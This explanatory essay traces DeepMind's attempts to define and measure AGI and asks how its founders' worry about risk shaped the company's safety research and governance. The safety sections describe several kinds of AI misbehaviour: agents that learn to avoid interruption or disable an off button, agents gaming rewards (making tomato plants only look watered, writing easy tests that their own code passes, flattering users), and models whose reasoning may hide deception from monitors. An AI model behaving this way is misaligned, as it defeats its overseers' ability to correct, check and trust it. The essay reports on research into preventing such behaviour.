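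Training data is the best candidate for a future use of the theory. Grau-Moya and his co-authors proposed mixing the output of random programs into the data for large language models, and Li and Teng give a theoretical reason why this could help. Neither paper reports that DeepMind has done this for Gemini, and outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish full details of Gemini's training data.

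## How has DeepMind defined and measured general intelligence?

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that a definition of intelligence should ideally lead to a practical test. Four years later Legg, by then at DeepMind, published such a test with Joel Veness. DeepMind's researchers have since proposed several other ways to define or measure general intelligence. Most of them compare AI with people, a comparison Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided.

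### An intelligence test made of random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, the test that Legg had previewed in San Francisco the year before. The Legg-Hutter measure needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which nobody can calculate. Legg and Veness got around this by having a computer write the environments at random, bit by bit. A program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so simple environments appear more often and need no extra weight. An agent's estimated score is its average reward over $N$ sampled programs,

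$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V(\pi,p_i)$$

where $\hat V(\pi,p_i)$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ collected in one trial of program $p_i$.

The programs were written in BF, a language with eight symbols. On each turn, the program reads the agent's action, then prints a reward and an observation. For example, the program `,..` reads the action and prints it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation, so an agent does best by always choosing the highest-numbered action. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve luck. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in one turn, since it might never finish. They also ran every program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

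They tested six agents. After 100,000 steps in each environment, the order from worst to best was:

1. an agent that acted at random;
2. one that tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations;
3. Q-learning, the method that DQN later used, in its simplest form;
4. a version of Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions;
5. the same version with the automatic learning rate from Legg's thesis;
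6. MC-AIXI.

MC-AIXI ranked lower on shorter runs because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn, and attempts to fix this failed. The other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score, but letting it look further back stopped helping at a depth of about eight.

Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test worked. The results show that sampling programs can produce stable, sensible rankings, but they are weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence, because the only check was whether they matched Legg and Veness's expectations, and the top two agents were partly their own work.

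### Why the test did not become a standard

The choice of reference machine remained a problem. Legg and Veness reported that small changes to BF made little difference, but they had tried only one language and called their result a single data point. They considered a more complex machine with three-dimensional space and simple physics built in, which would have made the test more like the real world but would have been much harder to build.

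The environments weren't very meaningful to people either. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols dull, and many with 30 symbols incomprehensible. In another team's related test with small random environments, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of those environments suited algorithms better than people. Few researchers would want to judge progress towards human-level AI by a test on which people do no better than a simple algorithm.

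Games were an attractive alternative because anyone can watch a program play *Breakout* and see whether it plays well. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed them that same month in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), partly because nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score. Veness then helped build the Atari test that DeepMind used for DQN.

Large language models made AIQ even less useful. The test gives an agent a few meaningless symbols and measures what it learns from scratch. It doesn't directly measure knowledge of law or chemistry, which is a large part of why people want to use these models.

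### Levels of AGI

By 2023 people were arguing about whether chatbots already counted as AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) responded in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* with a grid for classifying AI systems. The rows show how well a system performs, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The grid includes examples of systems as of 2023. Legg was one of the paper's eight authors, all from Google DeepMind.

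| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
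| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should focus on what a system can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious. It should consider both breadth and quality of performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not require a robot body. A system should qualify if it could do the work, even if nobody has put it to use. The definition should use tasks that people value in real life. It should also set out several levels, like those for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

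Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition already fitted the first two principles. The principle about valued tasks departs from that definition, because the Legg-Hutter measure counts every computable environment, useful or not. Deep Blue scores very low on that measure, but on the grid it is an exceptional narrow system, which is much closer to how most people would describe it.

The change also removes the reference machine, but someone now has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark. They thought a system should pass a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not all of them, and left the exact figure open. So, like the formula, the grid doesn't produce an exact score, although researchers could fix this by agreeing on a list of tasks.

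Comparing systems with people has other drawbacks. Legg had originally wanted a definition that would also fit both dogs and machines far more capable than humans. A dog has no obvious place on a scale of skilled adults, and a system slightly better than every human gets the same rating on the grid as one that is vastly better.

The comparison group also makes the "Competent" level harder to reach than it sounds. Morris and colleagues would judge English writing only against people fluent in English. If they treated other skills the same way, a competent general system would have to translate as well as an average translator, program as well as an average programmer, and so on across most cognitive tasks, which no single person can do.

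One of the nine definitions came from Suleyman, who had by then left DeepMind. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked using a complex, real-world task, but worried that an AI aiming only for profit might pursue it in ways nobody wanted. They placed Suleyman's definition at roughly the same level as Legg's, "Competent AGI".

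### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg's definition is less formal than the grid. In a post on X that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes, he defined AGI as an AI that does better than a typical person on nearly every cognitive task people can usually manage. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that this subtly changed a definition the two had discussed publicly the year before and dramatically moved the goalposts.

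Legg has since distinguished two kinds of AGI, which addresses part of that objection. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described to the broadcaster Hannah Fry a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do. Full AGI can achieve everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

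Frontier Voices adds a test from the same conversation. An AI reaches minimal AGI when it no longer makes mistakes on cognitive tasks that would be surprising from a person. An AI that can prove a difficult theorem but loses track of who is speaking in a short story would fail this test. Its ability to prove the theorem is irrelevant, because most people can't do that either.

The test is easy to understand, and a false claim of AGI is fairly easy to expose, since a few convincing failures are enough. It is harder to say when a system has passed, because testers could keep looking for failures indefinitely and may disagree about which ones are surprising.

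### A profile instead of a single score

In March 2026, DeepMind proposed a more systematic way to look for such failures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg as final author, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

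Testers would first give an AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent organisation should check the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people the AI beats in each faculty.

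A profile of scores for each faculty can show a weakness that an average could hide. For example, an AI might beat 99% of people in nine faculties but only 30% in memory. Its average would be about 92%, yet it might still forget instructions halfway through a job. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

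Beating the median in all ten faculties is also harder than performing like a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the actual proportion would be higher, but still well below half.

Legg's position had changed in one respect since 2007, when he and Hutter left abilities such as reasoning and planning out of their definition. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI and that AI may have others which people lack, and they describe their list as a practical starting point. That is a reasonable defence for a test meant to compare AI with people, though it means giving up the attempt to cover every possible mind.

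Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend including any built-in tools, since people will use the system with them. But if an AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

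The paper contains no results for real systems, only three invented profiles. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

### Hassabis's test

Hassabis sets a higher standard than minimal AGI. According to 程, he dismisses high scores on fixed tests of science, mathematics and programming as improvements on narrow tasks. He expects an AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and above all to think of something original.

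His proposed test is to give an AI only what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test. 程 describes a version with a cut-off of 1901, in which the AI has to produce Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity.

By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, which was his starting point for general relativity. An AI given only material up to 1911 would therefore begin with an important clue. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein several years and the help of a mathematician friend.

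A DeepMind researcher doubts that language models could pass this test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too few observations to have found his theory just by looking for a short description of the data. He thinks a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't arrive at the assumptions themselves. He suggests that models may need to simulate the physical world to arrive at them.

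Zahavy's argument also raises a difficulty for the idea that prediction is the core of intelligence. Even an ideal predictor like Solomonoff's might have failed to pick out general relativity in 1911. Its hypotheses would include general relativity, because a program can compute the theory's predictions, but it might not have given the theory much weight because there was so little data to separate the theory from its rivals.

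金融界's *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026) reports that an independent researcher, Michael Hla, has trained a model called GPT-1900 to try to rediscover both theories of relativity. Any such attempt has to exclude later physics from the training data, which leaves far less text than modern models learn from, so a model could fail because it had too little training data. Passing would be impressive, but almost no human could do it, so the test is more informative about full AGI than about minimal AGI.

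### From the median person to universal AI

In the third section of *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues return to the Legg-Hutter measure and describe three points on a single scale of intelligence. AGI performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI does better than large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about. Universal AI, in the form of AIXI, is at the upper end of the scale.

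To make ASI more concrete, they ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. ASI would reliably do better than the experts in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of human work in at most one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could, in theory, build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

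Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that people can no longer improve by helping. They rejected this partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people can use AI to extend their own abilities. Their chosen definition leaves a huge gap between AGI and ASI. An AI that matched human experts in every field would fall in that gap, though they acknowledge that one could reasonably call it a kind of superintelligence.

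Their definition of AGI is less consistent with the earlier grid than they imply. They equate the median person with "Competent AGI", but Morris and colleagues set that level at the median *skilled* adult. The difference is large for a skill like programming, which the median person can barely do.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending far beyond people, which also lets them avoid giving exact thresholds for AGI and ASI. They write that their use of the score "is not literal", and they didn't try to calculate it for a person, a Gemini model or an ASI.

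DeepMind was wise not to use the universal intelligence formula literally, because it gives most of its weight to very simple environments, and a human-level system might already do well in many of these. An ASI could then score only slightly higher than an AGI, even if the ASI could do the work of an entire scientific field.

If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest focusing on tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding other tasks would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees, so they also mention giving those tasks less weight instead. This would bring the Legg-Hutter measure closer to "Levels of AGI", but someone would again have to decide which tasks people care about.

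They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it would be unfair to compare it with an already trained language model without first giving AIXI the same data. Even then, a specialised model might do better on a particular benchmark, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only over a broad enough range of tasks.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The term had once mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

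Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train the model (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), so his opinion can't have depended on Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

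Legg also thought the announcements were premature. He runs research at a competitor, so he had a commercial reason to disagree, just as Brockman and Huang had reasons to celebrate, but his view was consistent with his earlier statements. That same month he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika introduced the DeepMind Institute with an essay that begins "As we near AGI", which implies that AGI hadn't arrived.

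The definitions lead to different verdicts on Astra.

| Definition | Did Astra meet it in September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Yes, since ChatGPT had met it in 2023 |
| Minimal AGI | Not in Legg's view |
| Above the median in all ten faculties | Unknown without the full set of tests |
| OpenAI's definition | Legg thought not; Brockman made no formal claim |
| Hassabis's full range of human abilities | No, since he still expected it to take two to three years |
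| ASI | No |
| Legg-Hutter measure | Nobody can calculate the score |

Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, but an AI could easily fail that definition and still be minimal AGI. OpenAI's charter requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues placed that definition at "Exceptional AGI", two levels above Legg's own. 凤凰网科技 gives a weaker version of OpenAI's definition, in which the AI only has to be able to do most valuable cognitive work. Failing that version would be stronger evidence that Astra is not minimal AGI.

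Astra's results were uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't show where Astra would rank among skilled adults, so they can't be used to place it on DeepMind's grid.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Legg's original idea. It puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the AI has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues would probably count that software as part of the system, which would make the higher score the relevant one. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.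 That is strong evidence that it can learn new tasks efficiently, though the test's creators warn that a near-perfect score doesn't prove an AI is AGI.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, produced by a model even more capable than Astra. AGI Society points out that the proof can't count as evidence about Astra, which only helped to check it. The proof does suggest that a verdict on the best public model may already be out of date, because a company may have a better model internally.

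Some people outside the leading labs sided with Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Its example was Marcus, who has bet on a list of ten tasks, several of which Forrester considered superhuman. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. The accusation has some merit against Marcus and Hassabis, whose tests most people would fail, but it doesn't apply to Legg's minimal AGI, which requires only what people can typically do. To defend his verdict, Legg would need to point to ordinary cognitive tasks that Astra still gets wrong.

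## Did the founders' worry about risk change how DeepMind was run?

Legg thought AGI could be a catastrophe and still set out to build it. His co-founders publicly shared at least part of his concern. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that they had been urging people for years to think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. Their concern clearly affected DeepMind's research, but it had much less effect on who controls the results, because Google ended up with nearly all the power the founders had tried to keep from it.

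### Legg's safety team

According to tianpan.co (2026), which summarises Mallaby's book, Legg led DeepMind's research on AGI safety and was the first person at a major AI lab to have that role. The claim that he was first is plausible but easy to satisfy, since hardly any other lab was trying to build AGI at the time. DeepMind's first well-known paper on AGI safety appeared in 2016, more than five years after the company started.

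Legg was also chief scientist, a title he still had in 2019, so he had a say in whom the company hired. Several of the early safety researchers came from universal AI research. Jan Leike, who had proved with Hutter that a bad reference machine can ruin AIXI's performance, joined soon after finishing his doctorate under Hutter. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, studied agents that interfere with their own rewards. Laurent Orseau had written about versions of AIXI that could rewrite their own programs. Few researchers outside the field had thought carefully about what an extremely capable agent might do, so it was a sensible place to recruit.

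DeepMind also hired the political philosopher Iason Gabriel in 2017. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026) reports that the founders wanted philosophers involved before the technology matured. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the hardest part of giving an AI values is deciding who gets to choose them.

### Agents that people can interrupt

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it earns no reward once it is off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, looked for learning methods that don't create this incentive.

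Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more boxes from outside. Fetching is more useful, but it often rains, and then someone has to stop the robot and carry it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside earns little reward and stay inside. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off button.

As an invented example, suppose sorting earns 3 points and fetching earns 5, but a person interrupts half the fetching trips, which then earn nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning method, estimates the value of going outside from the action that actually came next. Half the time that was the forced return, so the estimate settles at about 2.5, less than the value of sorting, and the robot stays inside. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot got to take it. Its estimate stays at 5, so the robot keeps going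 outside despite the interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change fixes Sarsa. They also showed how to modify an ideal, uncomputable agent like AIXI, at least for deterministic environments. In each case, the interruptions must leave the agent enough freedom to keep exploring.

The solution works because the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. This is harder to achieve with an agent that predicts what its supervisors will do, because it has to ignore what it knows about future interruptions. The paper therefore solves the problem for some learning methods, but doesn't show that a highly capable system trained in another way would let people switch it off.

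### When the reward is wrong

Universal AI assumes that the reward an agent sees is the true one. Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, a faulty sensor or a software bug can make the observed reward wrong. They proved that without further assumptions no agent can be sure of doing well, because a world where a high reward is real can look exactly like one where it is an error.

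They found two partial remedies. One is to give the agent several sources of information about the same situation, so it can check them against each other. The other is to have it pick at random from the situations with good readings instead of seeking the best. If 100 rooms have high readings and the highest comes from a broken sensor, an agent that maximises reward goes straight to that room, while an agent that picks at random goes there only 1% of the time.

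*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Legg and six colleagues, turned problems like these into eight small tests on a grid of squares. In one, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by stepping on a square with a bucket. In another, a drink of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent act mostly at random from then on. The whisky test is one of the situations that AIXI's definition leaves out.

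The researchers tried two of the best deep reinforcement learning programs of the time, and neither solved the tests satisfactorily. Four of the tests have a hidden score for what the designers really wanted. In those four, the programs tended to collect plenty of visible reward but do badly on the hidden score. They had no information that would have led them to behave differently, so better learning methods won't fix a reward that leaves something out.

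One way around this is to learn the reward from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Leike and Legg, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward $R$ that would explain the answers, using

$$P(\text{prefer A to B})=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

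If clip A's reward is one point higher than clip B's, a person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The agent trained on the learned reward while people continued to compare clips. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a behavior for which it would be difficult to write a reward by hand.

This paper probably had more practical influence than the others, and not only on safety. OpenAI later used the same approach to train its language models, including ChatGPT, to follow instructions. Research that Legg supported because he was worried about AGI helped make chatbots good enough to sell, which made competition between AI companies much more intense.

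### A different method by 2025

By 2025 DeepMind had a much broader plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah, Legg, Anca Dragan and colleagues planned for "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level on DeepMind's grid, which they thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. They focused on two dangers: people using an AI to cause harm, and the AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes.

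The earlier papers were mostly attempts to guarantee how a simple or ideal agent would behave. Shah and his co-authors instead considered the kind of model that companies were already training, and assumed that any single protection might fail. They proposed two defences against an AI with bad aims. The first is to train the model well, with help from other AI systems when its work becomes too difficult for people to judge. For example, one copy of a model could look for flaws in another's answer. The second is to treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

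This plan is easier to apply than a theorem about AIXI, and researchers can improve it as they learn more. But it doesn't prove that the defences will hold, and it depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to notice problems in weaker models first.

Some of the older analysis remains useful. In another 2025 paper, on a method called MONA, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind considered an AI that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write easy tests, because its later code will pass them. Under MONA, an overseer judges the tests on their merits, and the AI gets no credit for writing tests that its code later passes. This removes the incentive to write easy tests, but the AI may also miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognise.

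Concern about AI's effects has also influenced Google's products. 虎嗅网 reports that work by Gabriel's team on flattery by chatbots affected how Google trains Gemini. The team described flattery as a way of gaming a reward, since an AI that learns to win approval may learn that flattery is the easiest way to get it.

### The conditions of the 2014 sale

When Google bought DeepMind for £400 million, the founders insisted that nobody use their technology for weapons and that an independent committee oversee the deployment of any AGI, according to TBPN Digest. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an ethics board control of any AGI the company built. Google kept the board's membership secret, though one of Hodson's sources said all three founders were on it.

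The founders could ask for this because Facebook and Elon Musk also wanted to buy the company. But safety doesn't seem to have determined which buyer they chose. According to millicosm, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power, and he turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

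DeepMind's safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. By most accounts the board never met again. It is difficult to find people who understand such plans well enough to oversee them and have no interest in doing the same thing.

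According to millicosm, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. In 2016 he also set up a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise DeepMind's health projects. News had recently broken that a London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for work on an app that detects kidney damage. The UK's data protection regulator ruled the following year that the trust had broken the law. The panel could publish criticism but had no power over the company's structure, and DeepMind disbanded it after Google announced that it was taking over the health team. A review in The Wire counts the panel among the failed attempts at governance in Mallaby's book.

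### The bid for independence and Suleyman's departure

Hassabis spent years trying to get DeepMind out of Google, or at least make it more independent. Mallaby said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that he had devoted a chapter to these attempts and that Hassabis was unhappy about it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's talks with Google had ended that spring without success. DeepMind had wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee its work.

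Google had little reason to agree. Mallaby estimates that it was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. The founders had been in a strong position before the sale, when several buyers were competing for the company, but afterwards they needed Google's money and computers more than Google needed their consent.

Suleyman had left by then. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) announced the departure warmly, crediting Suleyman with helping to start the company and with projects that cut energy use in Google's data centres and improved Android batteries. He didn't mention that Suleyman had been on leave since the summer. It later emerged that employees had complained of bullying, and that DeepMind had taken away most of Suleyman's management duties. Suleyman apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard.

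These complaints make it misleading to describe his departure as a protest about safety. Still, DeepMind lost the founder who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, and the talks with Google failed less than two years later.

Since Kavukcuoglu took over in August 2026, no founder has been in charge of DeepMind's daily work. Hassabis told staff at the time, according to Nolan, that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, but he will have less direct control over many of those steps.

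### The pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google made its own promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It did so after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. In 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

Google dropped the promise in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new policy, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should be ahead. 虎嗅网 reports that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", contrary to the terms of the 2014 sale. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has fallen short of his commitment on military use.

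Hassabis could reasonably change his mind about military work as other countries' armed forces adopted AI. But the founders presumably wanted the condition in 2014 because they expected military work to look attractive to Google one day, and when it did, the condition didn't prevent Google from doing it.

### The DeepMind Institute

Legg and Hassabis have directed the DeepMind Institute with Manyika since September 2026. The institute is the founders' latest attempt to influence what happens with AGI. Constantin reports that in their opening essay, the directors identify cyberattacks and biological threats as current risks, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. The first essays the institute lists include an assessment of eleven economic policies for a world with advanced AI and a proposal by Hassabis for testing the most capable models.

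In another of the essays, Shah and Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check those steps for signs of deception. 凤凰网科技 reports that Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in this kind of transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They think competition may weaken companies' incentive to preserve it and that regulation could help. They are criticising a competitor's product, but their argument applies equally to Gemini.

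In September, Legg warned that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that companies slow their releases. Legg found the proposal "interesting directionally" but said that people still had to work out how to do it.

The institute can't do that for Google. It publishes essays, which according to its own disclaimer don't represent Google's official view. The 2014 ethics board was supposed to control AGI itself. The institute may still do some good by informing the public and governments, which have powers DeepMind's founders no longer have.

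### Did concern about AGI start a race to build it?

Critics argue that DeepMind's founders helped start the race they feared. Some of the history supports this. Musk once told Hassabis that if something went wrong on Earth, people could go to Mars. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. According to Mallaby, Musk was silent for a long time and then said he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and helped found OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic.

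Mallaby says that every early AI lab began with people who were determined not to destroy humanity. They also had similar reasons for going ahead. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who would become OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was justifying a competitor to DeepMind with the same argument that had justified DeepMind, that AGI is coming anyway and careful people should build it. The more people act on this argument, the more likely AGI becomes.

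Hassabis originally planned to reduce the danger of a race by bringing the best researchers together in a single project, which millicosm compares to the Manhattan Project. Legg had warned in 2009 against relying on one central project, though he was writing about a different plan. Hassabis's plan required other ambitious people to let him lead, but Musk and Altman had no reason to do so.

The founders' best defence is that the race would have started without them. In late 2012, a year before DeepMind published its Atari results, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding for a small company founded by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who had just built the image-recognition network AlexNet. The Transformer was developed elsewhere in Google. Companies with enormous computing resources had plenty of their own commercial reasons to develop deep learning.

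That defence explains why somebody would build powerful AI better than it explains why so many companies had to compete so fiercely. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer at millicosm is unconvinced, because Musk and Altman seem to have started their race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, and because even hostile countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that people have held back other technologies that looked valuable, such as human cloning.

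According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. The wording comes from a summary of an interview with Mallaby, so it may not be exactly what Hassabis said. It fits a remark that 虎嗅网 attributes to him, that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully than the competition now allows.

Mallaby is sympathetic to Hassabis. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI wouldn't be any safer if Hassabis resigned and became a physics professor. He thinks governments have to set the rules, because it doesn't help much if two labs are careful and eight are not. He gives the example of Amodei, who refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Hassabis prefers to work behind the scenes. In 2023 he suggested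 to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that Britain should host a summit on AI safety with China present, and Sunak did. The UK also set up an AI safety institute, and a DeepMind researcher became its chief scientist.

Better evidence about the past could settle part of the disagreement. If records from Google, Microsoft and others showed that they greatly increased their AI budgets in response to DeepMind, the critics would have a strong case that DeepMind brought AGI closer. If those budgets were already rising because of AlexNet, DeepMind probably mattered less. The clearest evidence so far is the emails from OpenAI's founding, which show that fear of Google and DeepMind led to the creation of at least one major competitor.

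DeepMind was ahead of most competitors for years, which makes it easier to test whether careful builders make a difference when they lead. It used some of that time for safety research that others could build on. But its lead didn't result in much restraint later. Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back, mainly because it feared that their mistakes would damage its reputation, according to TBPN Digest. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google hurried to catch up. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians later accused Google of breaking an international commitment. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

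The founders' case would be much stronger if Google held back a profitable model on safety grounds while its competitors released theirs. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for extra protections once a model develops certain dangerous abilities. But under a 2025 version, Google's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.
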